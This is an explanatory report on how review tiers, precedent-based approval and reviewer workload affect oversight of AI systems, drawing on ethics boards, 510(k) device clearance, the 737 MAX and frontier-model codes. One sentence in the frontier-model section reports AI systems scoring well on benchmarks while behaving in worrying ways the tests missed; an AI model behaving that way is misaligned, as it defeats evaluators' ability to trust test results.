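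A standard based on daily life also shifts as daily life changes. In *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* (2024), Schmit, Ferdinand and colleagues consulted IRB professionals about studies that link existing records without contacting anyone. Of the 13 who completed all three rounds, 11 agreed that such studies expose people to no more risk than ordinary life in a digital society, which makes the studies minimal-risk. By the majority's reasoning, research on personal records becomes easier to classify as minimal-risk as data breaches become more common, even though a breach does as much harm as before.

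Like many uses of AI, these studies process records about people who never meet the project team. In separate focus groups, Schmit and colleagues asked 11 experts about the risks of software for linking records. The experts ranked flawed research, including errors by users or the software, near the top. Such errors can hurt people whose records were never in the data, and the definition of minimal risk does not readily cover this harm.

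### Who decides that a study is exempt

Federal rules allow investigators to decide on their own that a study is exempt, as long as the decision is accurate, according to an FAQ from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees federally funded health research. OHRP has long advised institutions not to allow this because of the conflict of interest, though it accepts that some will do so to reduce delay.

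Institutions differ in how they decide which research is exempt. The University of Virginia forbids investigators to exempt their own projects and leaves the decision to experienced board staff. At Iowa State University, investigators answer yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions in an online "wizard", which requires no written description and certifies eligible projects automatically. Loe and Winkelman examined how institutions handle exempt research and found that many had no clearly stated policy.

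Iowa State's form is quick to complete, but it omits the project description, so the wizard can't check the researcher's answers against it. A staff member who reads that a project will interview teenagers about drug use can see that "no sensitive topics" is the wrong answer.

In 2015 federal officials proposed a national web tool that would tell investigators whether their studies were exempt. They left it out of the final rule, partly because no such tool was in wide use, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*. Researchers stood to save time, but they had objected that they could not support a tool they had not been able to review and validate.

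By then a pilot was under way. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal funds, launched it in 2014 to show that investigators could use an automated form to determine accurately whether their own studies were exempt. Temple University's *IRB Wizard*, a set of instructions for participants, describes the pilot as a comparison of determinations.

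Comparing investigators' exemption decisions with those of board staff is the right test, but the overall rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose investigators use a form on 200 studies and board staff consider 180 of them exempt. Investigators who called all 200 exempt would agree with the staff 90 percent of the time but miss every study that needed review. The useful measure is how many of the other 20 studies the form identifies. A good score would still show only that investigators agree with one institution's staff, and staff at another institution might disagree.

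### How the 2018 rules widened exemptions

Federal agencies published a major revision of the Common Rule in January 2017. People call it the 2018 Common Rule after its planned start date, though most of it took effect in January 2019. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) says the revision aims to better protect participants and reduce "burden, delay, and ambiguity" for investigators.

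Walch-Patterson (2020), in *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, compares the old and new exemptions. Under the old rules, a survey lost its exemption if researchers recorded identities and a leak could expose the participants to prosecution or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. Such a survey can now be exempt if a board chair or the chair's designee conducts a "limited review" of its privacy protections. For example, a survey asking named employees about illegal drug use previously needed expedited or full review, but may now need only a limited review.

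The revision also created an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand. The interventions must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. One example is having some students take a test in silence while others listen to music. Most expedited studies outside the FDA's rules no longer need annual review.

An earlier draft would have gone further by excluding whole classes of research, including some surveys and interviews, from any review. Officials dropped the idea after commenters asked who would decide that an exclusion applied and how the decision would be documented.

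The new rules did not remove the ambiguity. Walch-Patterson points out that they give little detail about limited review, and that a reviewer could reasonably exempt a given survey, send it to expedited review, or ask the researcher for more information.

The effect on how many studies receive lighter review seems to vary. Young reports that the number of exempt studies at the University at Albany changed only slightly, with a handful of psychology projects moving down from expedited review. In *Balancing act*, an official at another university describes local changes that widened exemptions and extended some yearly reviews to every two years. Those changes affected 38 percent of the projects before the social and behavioral board and 20 percent of new projects at the health sciences board. Neither university's figures show whether the old process would have caught serious problems in any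 of the studies that moved to lighter review.

### One study, several boards

When a study runs at many sites, ethics boards sometimes assign the same proposal to different levels of review. *Medical students as human subjects in educational research* (Sarpel, Hopkins and colleagues, 2013) describes the WISE trial, which tested online lessons about appendicitis and narrowed neck arteries on students at seven US medical schools. Participation took about three hours over a surgery rotation of 8 to 12 weeks. One board gave the trial full review, four expedited it and two declared it exempt. One board required written consent in addition to the online form.

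In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed a study in which nurses at 14 hospitals noted everyday equipment and process failures on pocket cards. Twelve hospitals obtained approval through expedited review and two through a full board.

| Study | Sites | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online surgery lessons (WISE) | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
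| Earlier medical education trial, cited by Sarpel and colleagues | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Nurses' reports of failures | 14 | 0 | 12 | 2 |

The decisions at different sites were not fully independent. New York University's board gave WISE its full review before the other six schools received the protocol, so those boards may have been less strict because another board had already approved it. One of the 14 hospitals accepted the approval of the university that coordinated the nursing study. The coordinators had also sent every hospital the same template application and consent form, which probably helped the boards agree.

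All three studies were close to harmless, so putting one in the wrong tier had little effect except on paperwork. The comparisons show that boards draw the line between low tiers in different places, but not that they approve dangerous research with too little review. A trial of a new drug would have gone to a full board at every site.

In the nursing study, hospitals took an average of 45 business days to submit their applications, 14 to get approval and another 30 to start, so review took up about a sixth of the total. Patel and colleagues do not report separate times for expedited and full review, so it is unclear how much time the faster route saved. Their figures do suggest that simpler forms might save more time than lighter review, which is worth considering for any AI program that plans to remove its reviewers to speed things up.

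Neither team measured how carefully the boards read. Expedited review replaces a group of at least five people from varied backgrounds with one person, so something is probably lost. But single readers do more than rubber-stamp studies. At two of the hospitals that used expedited review, the boards raised concerns about the security of the nursing study's database and approved the study only after the coordinators explained their safeguards.

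### How board chairs rate risks to children

The most detailed evidence on disagreement concerns research on children. A US board may approve a study that offers a child no direct benefit only if the risk is minimal or a "minor increase" over minimal. Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned the chairs of 188 boards for *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004) and asked them to rate procedures performed on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research.

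| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyogram (a test of muscle activity) | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

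The remaining chairs did not know. A rating in the last column means the board could not approve the procedure without a direct benefit to the child. About a quarter of chairs would therefore have blocked an allergy skin test that two-thirds would have allowed.

Eighty percent of the chairs had served on a board for at least six years, so inexperience does not explain the split. But only about half said they were very familiar with the federal rules on research with children.

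Some ratings were hard to reconcile with the definition of minimal risk. Allergy skin tests are a routine medical examination, yet 70 percent of chairs rated them above minimal risk. A child's car trip across town at rush hour is an ordinary part of daily life, and Shah and colleagues estimate that it carries about a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. But 59 percent of chairs thought that a drug study with the same risk far exceeded minimal risk.

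Ten percent of chairs also counted payment for taking part as a direct benefit, although federal guidance says that boards should not. A board that accepted this view could approve procedures that would otherwise be too risky for children.

In the 2002 telephone survey, each chair answered alone about procedures described only in a phrase. Boards might agree more often if they had a full protocol and an hour to discuss it. The survey is still a warning for AI programs, most of which have newer definitions and less experienced reviewers.

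### The undercover test

In 2008 and early 2009, GAO investigators submitted a fictitious study to three real, independent boards, meaning boards with no ties to an organization that conducts or sponsors research. Kutz (2009) described the test to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. The investigators invented a device to help women heal after surgery, which matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices. They also forged a résumé and a medical license for an imaginary researcher.

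Two boards asked questions that the investigators could not answer. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would mark incisions. A member of the second board called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and the board voted unanimously to reject it.

The third board approved the study unanimously after minor edits. Its minutes described the plan as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device, and no one checked the FDA's public database, which had no record of it. ProPublica identified the board as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast, which later closed, said afterward that it had trusted its members' credentials and had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions".

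The test covered only three boards, which the investigators had deliberately picked for their light initial paperwork, so the one failure can't be used to estimate a national rate. The test is more useful as an example of how review fails. Coast's members met, discussed the study and voted, so the failure was in full review, which had a low *r* in the detection formula, and not in the fast track. Coast accepted a statement that it could have checked in minutes, while the other two boards asked for evidence. Someone reviewing an AI system makes the same mistake if they accept a team's word that "the vendor has tested this for bias".

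The investigators also set up a fake board, run from a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a proposal to add a clinic to a trial of invasive surgery, and five others inquired. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) registered the fake board and then accepted it as the reviewer for the investigators' fake device company. Officials told GAO that the department did not check whether the information in such applications was true.

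### Oversight without a measure of protection

In a 2023 audit, GAO found that federal agencies rarely inspect boards. OHRP had inspected an average of seven a year since 2010, less than 1 percent of those it oversees. The FDA averaged 133 a year. Neither agency had worked out how many inspections it needed, and both based the number on available resources.

The two agencies' results are not directly comparable. The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in only 4 percent of its inspections, while OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52 percent of its routine inspections. But the agencies mostly inspected different kinds of boards, and the FDA's 4 percent leaves out inspections that turned up only lesser faults.

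Both agencies select boards for inspection partly by how many studies they review, but those numbers are unreliable. GAO found that 96 organizations, which ran 301 boards in total, had each reported the same count for all of their boards. One had entered the combined total for its eight boards under every board, which made each look about eight times as busy as it was. OHRP did not verify the figures. These errors make it hard to tell which boards are busy, and therefore hard to study whether busier boards find fewer problems.

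Neither agency had ever assessed how well boards protect people. Inspectors check whether a board follows the regulations, keeps minutes and has written procedures, but a board could do all of this and still miss dangerous studies. The HHS inspector general called for work on performance measures in 1998, and a presidential commission made a similar recommendation in 2011.

Nobody has produced a measure of how well boards protect participants, and there are good reasons for this. Sponsors, investigators and hospitals also protect participants, so the absence of injuries in a study may not be due to its board. Officials considered a national database of injuries and other adverse events, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the numbers would be valid. GAO lists some substitutes, including peer audits of board meetings, surveys of participants, and mock protocols that test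 whether a board spots the key ethical issues. GAO's own undercover study in effect used a mock protocol, which AI reviewers would call a seeded case.

GAO recommended that HHS bring experts together to examine ways of measuring the boards' effectiveness and adopt them "as appropriate". HHS held meetings in 2023 and 2024, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, though it noted that HHS had adopted no new approach. Boards still have no accepted measure of whether they work after about half a century of operation.

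The FDA has at least begun to direct its inspections better. It found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times the current number.

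### The case against too much review

Critics of the boards argue that they already examine too much, and the students in the WISE trial would probably agree. When researchers asked them in focus groups whether they felt vulnerable as research subjects, most were baffled, and one called the idea insulting. They saw time as the only real burden.

Too much review can also do harm. Patel and colleagues recount a project in Michigan hospitals that aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. The board at Johns Hopkins judged the project exempt. After the results appeared, OHRP said that Hopkins and the hospitals should have obtained full board approval and patients' consent. If hospitals have to wait for a board before they adopt better hygiene, some patients will get infections they could have avoided. Boards seldom have to answer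 for this harm, because nobody can identify which patients suffered it.

Reviewing low-risk studies also leaves less time for risky ones, as happened with the old AI assessments in New South Wales. The official quoted in *Balancing act* said that yearly reviews of minimal-risk projects did not protect participants any further. If so, ending them freed the board's time without making participants less safe.

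IFP, a US think tank, argues that boards based at research institutions face no pressure to improve. It proposes letting federally funded investigators choose any accredited board, so that boards have to compete. The share of investigational drug research reviewed by independent boards had already risen from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021.

Competition would probably make review faster, and it might make boards explain their decisions better. But GAO's fake board attracted business by promising quick approval. Investigators can easily compare boards on speed and price, but not on how many serious problems they find. Until someone measures that, a careful board that asks for the animal data may lose customers to one that doesn't. The same would apply when companies choose an outside AI auditor.

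### What carries over to AI review

The boards' experience with sorting studies into tiers is the part most applicable to AI review. Boards have a shared federal definition, decades of practice and members who specialize in the work, yet they still assign the same study to different tiers. An organization with a new AI questionnaire should expect at least as much disagreement. Before relying on its tiers, it can measure that disagreement with little effort by asking several people to classify the same proposals separately.

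OHRP's advice about conflicts of interest also applies to AI project teams, which have the same reason as investigators to prefer the lightest tier and often know less about the rules. Someone outside the team should confirm low ratings, or at least be able to read a plain description of the project alongside the team's answers.

A board's mistakes are also less dangerous than those of someone reviewing AI systems, because research participants usually know they are in a study and can leave. In the WISE trial, 80 percent of the students who enrolled skipped at least one assessment, with no penalty. People who ask a benefits chatbot whether they qualify may not know its answers need checking, and they cannot easily withdraw from the benefits system. A fast track that is acceptable for surveys may therefore be too loose for AI that affects people who never agreed to it.

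None of this evidence shows that boards became less careful over time. The multi-site comparisons and the survey of chairs each cover a single period, and boards could disagree with one another whether scrutiny had improved, declined or stayed the same. GAO's 1996 report *Protecting Human Research Subjects* comes closest to claiming a decline. It warned that pressures on time and resources "have reduced or threaten to reduce" the effectiveness of oversight, which leaves open whether the damage had already happened. To settle the question, researchers would have to give similar boards the same flawed protocols several years apart and count how many they caught each time.

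## Approval by likeness to something already approved

Ethics boards disagree partly because each board judges a study from scratch. An organization can avoid some of this disagreement by following precedent. Reviewers approve a proposal that closely resembles one they have already approved, relying largely on the earlier evidence. This is quick and often sensible, but each time a newly approved version becomes the precedent for the next, reviewers apply the original evidence to a proposal less like the one it was gathered for.

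### From summaries to a claims queue

Suppose a benefits agency fully reviews an AI tool that summarizes its internal policy documents. Reviewers check 200 summaries against the originals, find few errors and approve the tool. Over the next two years the team proposes four changes, and a reviewer compares each new version with the one before it.

| Change | Why it looks minor | What nobody has tested |
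|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool also summarizes claimants' files | Same software, same task | Accuracy on medical records and handwritten letters |
| 2. It highlights missing documents and inconsistencies | Good summaries already mention them | Whether it flags some groups' files more often |
| 3. It labels files with many highlights "complex" | It only counts what staff can already see | Whether the labels are right |
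| 4. It sorts the caseworkers' queue, simple files first | Many caseworkers already start with the simple files | What happens to the people who wait |

Each change looks reasonable compared with the previous version, but the fourth version helps determine who gets paid first. A claimant with several disabilities and a long medical history probably has a thick file with more gaps, so the tool puts that person near the back of the queue. The agency's only thorough evidence is still a check of 200 summaries of policy documents. A claims-ranking tool proposed at the start would probably have faced full review.

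Small differences add up along a chain. If each version keeps 90 percent of the relevant features of the one before, the fourth may keep only about 66 percent of the original's (0.9⁴). Even that figure can understate the change, because some features matter far more than others. Sorting the queue might take a programmer an afternoon, yet it affects claimants more than the other three changes combined.

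This can happen even if the reviewers are attentive and apply the same standard every time, because they are comparing each proposal with the wrong version. If they had compared it with the last version to receive full review, they would probably have noticed the problem by the third change, with little extra work.

### The 510(k) route for medical devices

Since 1976, US law has let manufacturers bring many medical devices to market by showing that they resemble older ones. The route is called 510(k), after a section of the law, and the older device is called the predicate. Training slides from the FDA and DiMe's *510(k) Decision Making Flowchart* set out the questions that FDA reviewers work through:

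1. Is the predicate legally on the market? It may be a device from before the 1976 law, or one that the FDA has since cleared.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, the application fails.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, the new device is "substantially equivalent" and can go on sale.
4. If the characteristics differ, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the application fails.
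5. Are the manufacturer's methods for testing the differences acceptable, and do the data show equivalence?

A device of low to moderate risk with no predicate can go through a fuller review called De Novo. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

The 510(k) route is much more thorough than an AI fast track that gives an instant decision, since FDA staff examine every application. But they judge each device against an older one, called its predicate. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) points out that a finding of equivalence shows only that the new device is about as safe and effective as the predicate. If the predicate is dangerous, the new device may be too. The paper cites an estimate that about 4.3 percent of devices name a predicate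 that has been recalled.

"Predicate creep" is the process by which repeated small changes produce a device quite unlike the one originally tested. One example is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip that combined three characteristics the FDA had accepted in separate earlier devices. Nobody ran a clinical trial of the combination before it went on sale, and the hip was later recalled because it shed particles. A reviewer could have compared each characteristic with the earlier device that had it and found nothing wrong.

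Lefkovich and Rothenberg also traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. They found 50 devices in 15 product categories, including hand-held forceps and a gauze dissector. A chain of clearances can therefore link very different devices. This doesn't show that the robot is unsafe, since its manufacturer probably submitted additional tests along the way.

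The evidence at the start of a chain can also be hard to find. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each and found no public clinical data for any of them in the FDA's database. Several had no public summary, so the manufacturers may have had evidence that outsiders cannot see.

### AI devices and recalls

Nearly all AI medical devices authorized in the United States go through 510(k). Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorizations from September 1995 to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2 percent) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Yearly authorizations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Twenty-two of the 40 decisions under the fuller De Novo review created product categories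 in which the FDA later cleared 181 devices through 510(k).

In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) traced the predicates of AI devices the FDA cleared in 2024. Of 141 predicates, 137 had themselves been cleared through 510(k), and 50 were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. Machine-learning software can therefore reach the market because it resembles software that doesn't use machine learning. The median 510(k) review took 151 days, compared with 372 for De Novo, so manufacturers have a strong reason to find a predicate.

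Because 510(k) clearance does not require a prospective test on patients, some devices reach the market with little clinical evidence. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) asked whether FDA-authorized AI devices were more likely to be recalled if their public summaries reported no clinical validation. They matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3 percent). About 43 percent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

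After adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units and so have more chances to discover a fault.

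The adjustment doesn't separate pure software from scanners and monitors with AI inside, which can be recalled for faulty hardware. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this difference in a study of 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
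| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The raw gap in recalls between devices with and without a study is about threefold, but most of it disappears after adjustment. For a typical radiology device with hardware, Ren and colleagues estimate a one-year recall risk of 3.7 percent with a study and 4.9 percent without one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap heavily. When study information was missing, the hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. They still count missing information as a risk factor because they required only an 80 percent probability that the hazard was higher. For devices that combined software with hardware, the hazard was 4.45 times as high.

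Clinical testing probably prevents some recalls, but these studies cannot show how many. They also measure whether a device had its own evidence, not how many steps separated it from a well-tested earlier device. Individual cases, such as the hip implant, therefore document the harm from long chains of approvals better than statistics do.

Comparing recall rates between the routes would not settle the matter either. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices of all kinds and found that 97 percent of the recalled ones had come through 510(k). Yet devices with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices, most likely because only the riskiest devices need full approval. An organization that compares incidents in its AI fast track with those in full review will have the same problem, because the fast track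 can have fewer incidents per system and still let dangerous systems through.

### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to apply again. Developers who retrain their AI software every few months would have to either apply constantly or let their products become outdated. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application.

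According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), the three parts of a plan describe each planned modification, set out how the manufacturer will develop and test it and what results it must achieve, and assess the benefits and risks. If an update is outside the plan or fails its tests, the manufacturer will usually need a new application, and selling the changed device without one can be illegal.

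*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update of this kind to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose lung scarring. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on data from patients whose records had not been used in training. Its developers also had to show that it performed no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

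These plans handle small changes better than ordinary precedent does, because each update needs new evidence and must meet a target the FDA agreed to beforehand. A plan for the benefits agency's summarizer could have allowed retraining on new policy documents if the error rate on another 200 summaries stayed below a set limit, but it could not have covered a claims queue that nobody had yet thought of. The main weakness is that the manufacturer runs the tests and judges whether an update fits the plan.

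The law also limits gradual drift from one device to the next. If a predicate has a change control plan, a manufacturer must compare its new device with the predicate as it stood before any changes under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. This prevents a chain of predicates from growing through updates that no FDA reviewer has examined, and AI programs would benefit from a similar rule.

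Few manufacturers use the plans so far. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of 168 AI devices from 2024. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports a lower rate from a study covering 2023 to 2025, with 43 plans among 794 devices. All the elements that the researchers looked for were publicly reported for only 72 percent of those plans. The EU AI Act similarly allows for changes that a provider defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, so a vague plan might cover many changes.

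### The Macondo well

Reviewers can also compare a project with a class of earlier ones. US environmental law lets an agency define "categorical exclusions", types of activity it has found normally do no significant environmental harm. A project that fits one skips detailed environmental review. In April 2009 the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, applied an exclusion to BP's exploration plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The well blew out a year later in an explosion that killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months.

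The exclusion dated from the 1980s, before deepwater drilling became common, and Macondo lay under about 5,000 feet of water. The rules made an exception for relatively untested deep water. But each well that companies drill in deep water makes it seem less untested, whether or not anyone has studied what a blowout at that depth would do.

The presidential commission that investigated the disaster reported in January 2011 that the agency had carried out no meaningful environmental review of the well. The agency had relied on broader studies of oil leasing in the Gulf, which had not seriously examined a spill on this scale. The commission also criticized the law that gave officials only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, and found that the agency lacked the staff and expertise to keep up with the industry.

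The cement at the bottom of the well failed, the crew misread a pressure test and missed signs that oil and gas were rising, and the blowout preventer did not seal the well. The commission traced these failures mainly to poor management at BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and to weak regulation of drilling safety. It did not attribute the blowout itself to the exclusion.

An environmental review would probably not have caught the bad cement, but it could have forced BP and the agency to plan for a major spill, and the lack of such a plan made the damage worse. Macondo is good evidence that officials can keep using a category after the conditions they designed it for have changed, but weaker evidence that closer review would have prevented the accident.

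### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX as a variant of the 737, which it had first approved in 1967. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that modifying the old design was faster and cheaper for Boeing than building a new one, and spared airlines costly simulator training for their pilots. But the MAX's larger engines changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically.

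MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations in which the aircraft's nose was pitched steeply upward. During development, Boeing gave it more authority over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. Assessors judged each change acceptable when it was made, much as the reviewers did with the benefits agency's summarizer. Faulty sensor data set off MCAS on two flights, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, and 346 people died.

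Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Aviation regulators have long delegated work this way, since the manufacturer knows its aircraft best and the FAA could not staff every test. The US House transportation committee investigated and reported in September 2020 that these employees had conflicts of interest and that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. It also blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, and Boeing's decision to withhold information from the FAA and airlines.

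Other official inquiries disagreed about how much the variant route mattered. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function and that the FAA had received information about it in fragments. The panel recommended that regulators assess how a change affects the whole aircraft. But a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made the review more rigorous or the aircraft safer.

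Indonesian investigators found nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Several concerned the design and certification of MCAS. Others included a badly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency.

The international panel's finding is the most useful for AI review because reviewers who examine only what has changed can miss how it interacts with the rest of the system. The transportation secretary's committee may be right that a new certificate alone would not have prevented that, especially if the same Boeing employees had done the same work. But the prospect of avoiding simulator training gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a small addition, just as a team may describe a new ranking tool as a better summarizer.

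### Frontier models that are "similarly safe"

Developers of the most capable AI models often release new versions, many of which differ only slightly from earlier ones. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, therefore lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with another. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers of such models need not publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that they can skip independent external evaluation if they show that the model resembles one already known to comply with the code.

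To count as similar, a new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight capability benchmarks. It must also raise no materially different risk scenarios, and the developer must know of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk.

The code is stricter than 510(k) in one respect: the reference model must itself have met the code's requirements, so a long chain of models that merely resemble one another should not qualify. But the developer judges how alike the models are, and a developer that skips outside evaluation has fewer chances to discover a dangerous difference. Benchmarks are also an uncertain guide. Barkett and colleagues note that AI systems have often scored well on standard tests while behaving in worrying ways that the tests did not measure.

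Some developers have written similar rules for themselves. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last model given one. This meant at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other enhancements also triggered an assessment. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models, but included incremental updates only if they brought unexpectedly large gains in capability.

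Anthropic has since replaced that version of its policy, but the rule was well designed. It compared each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, so small improvements would eventually add up to trigger a new assessment. OpenAI's test for updates relied more on judgment, because someone had to decide what gain would have been expected.

Such rules are weak if the commitments around them are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent, and many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several companies also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released, which is approval by likeness to a product the company may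 never have been able to examine. If every company does this, they can all lower their standards together.

### When precedent deserves trust

There is a good case for relying on precedent. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) defends the 510(k) approach as right for most medical devices, and about 98 percent of devices that need premarket review go through it. A new thermometer, for example, does not need a clinical trial to show that thermometers work. If ten offices want the same AI summarizer and a full review takes 40 hours, reviewing each request separately takes 400 hours, while one full review and nine two-hour comparisons take 58. That leaves 342 hours for more dangerous proposals.

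Precedent also makes decisions more consistent. The seven ethics boards that put the same trial of online surgery lessons on three different review routes could have saved effort by following the first board's decision. But if the first decision is wrong, all the later ones will be wrong too.

An old precedent can still be sound. The FDA once proposed to publish a list of devices cleared on the basis of older predicates, but changed its approach after commenters pointed out that some implants have a long record of safe use. Draft FDA guidance recommends four practices for choosing a predicate, including avoiding devices with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Checking for such problems is a better test than age, but it depends on someone having looked for them after the device went on sale.

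Reviewers can reasonably rely on a precedent if it had a full review and the evidence is still on file. The new use should also have the same purpose, affect the same kinds of people and give the software the same permissions. If any of these differ, the team should test the difference. If the proposal combines several approved parts, the team should test the combination. An expiry date on each precedent would catch some of the cases that reviewers misjudge. The benefits agency's summarizer stops meeting these conditions at the first change, the move to claimants' files, when checking the difference would still take little work.

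## What reviewers catch when nearly everything passes

Good sorting and sound precedents only determine which files people read closely. Reviewers still have to find the flaws in those files, and this gets harder as the number of files grows and most turn out to be harmless. That could lower *r*, the term in the detection formula for the share of seriously flawed uses that full review catches.

### Longer queues or shorter reviews

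Suppose a review team can finish 50 cases a week. In the simplest queue model, cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, and the team reviews them in the order they arrive. The average case then spends 1/(capacity − arrivals) weeks in the system, including both the wait and the review.

| Cases arriving per week | Average time in the system |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 week (half a working day) |
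| 45 | 0.2 week (one working day) |
| 48 | 0.5 week (two and a half working days) |
| 49 | 1 week (five working days) |
| 50 or more | No stable average, because the backlog keeps growing |

When arrivals rise from 40 to 49 cases a week, an increase of less than a quarter, the average time a case takes grows tenfold, because a team with almost no slack cannot catch up after a busy week. A manager whose team receives 48 cases a week may not expect that one more a week will double the delay.

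Project teams complain about delays, so the manager may promise them an answer within a fixed time. If the caseload grows and the staff doesn't, reviewers can keep that promise only by spending less time on each case. A team with 150 reviewer-hours a week can give 50 cases three hours each, but 300 cases only half an hour each. Three hours is enough for a reviewer to read the test results for a benefits chatbot and ask why nobody tried it in Spanish, while in half an hour the same reviewer may only confirm that somebody attached a file of test results. Turnaround figures don't show this difference, because both reviews finish on time.

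AI can make the load worse by producing work faster than people can check it. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, gave the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. Hall said companies have a commercial reason to advertise the three minutes and leave out the 11 hours. A company that plans staffing around the three minutes will not have enough checkers.

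### Why people miss rare flaws

Even reviewers with plenty of time tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search for a target that appeared either often or rarely. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of the targets when half the trials contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Later experiments found the same effect in searches for road hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of disease in medical images.

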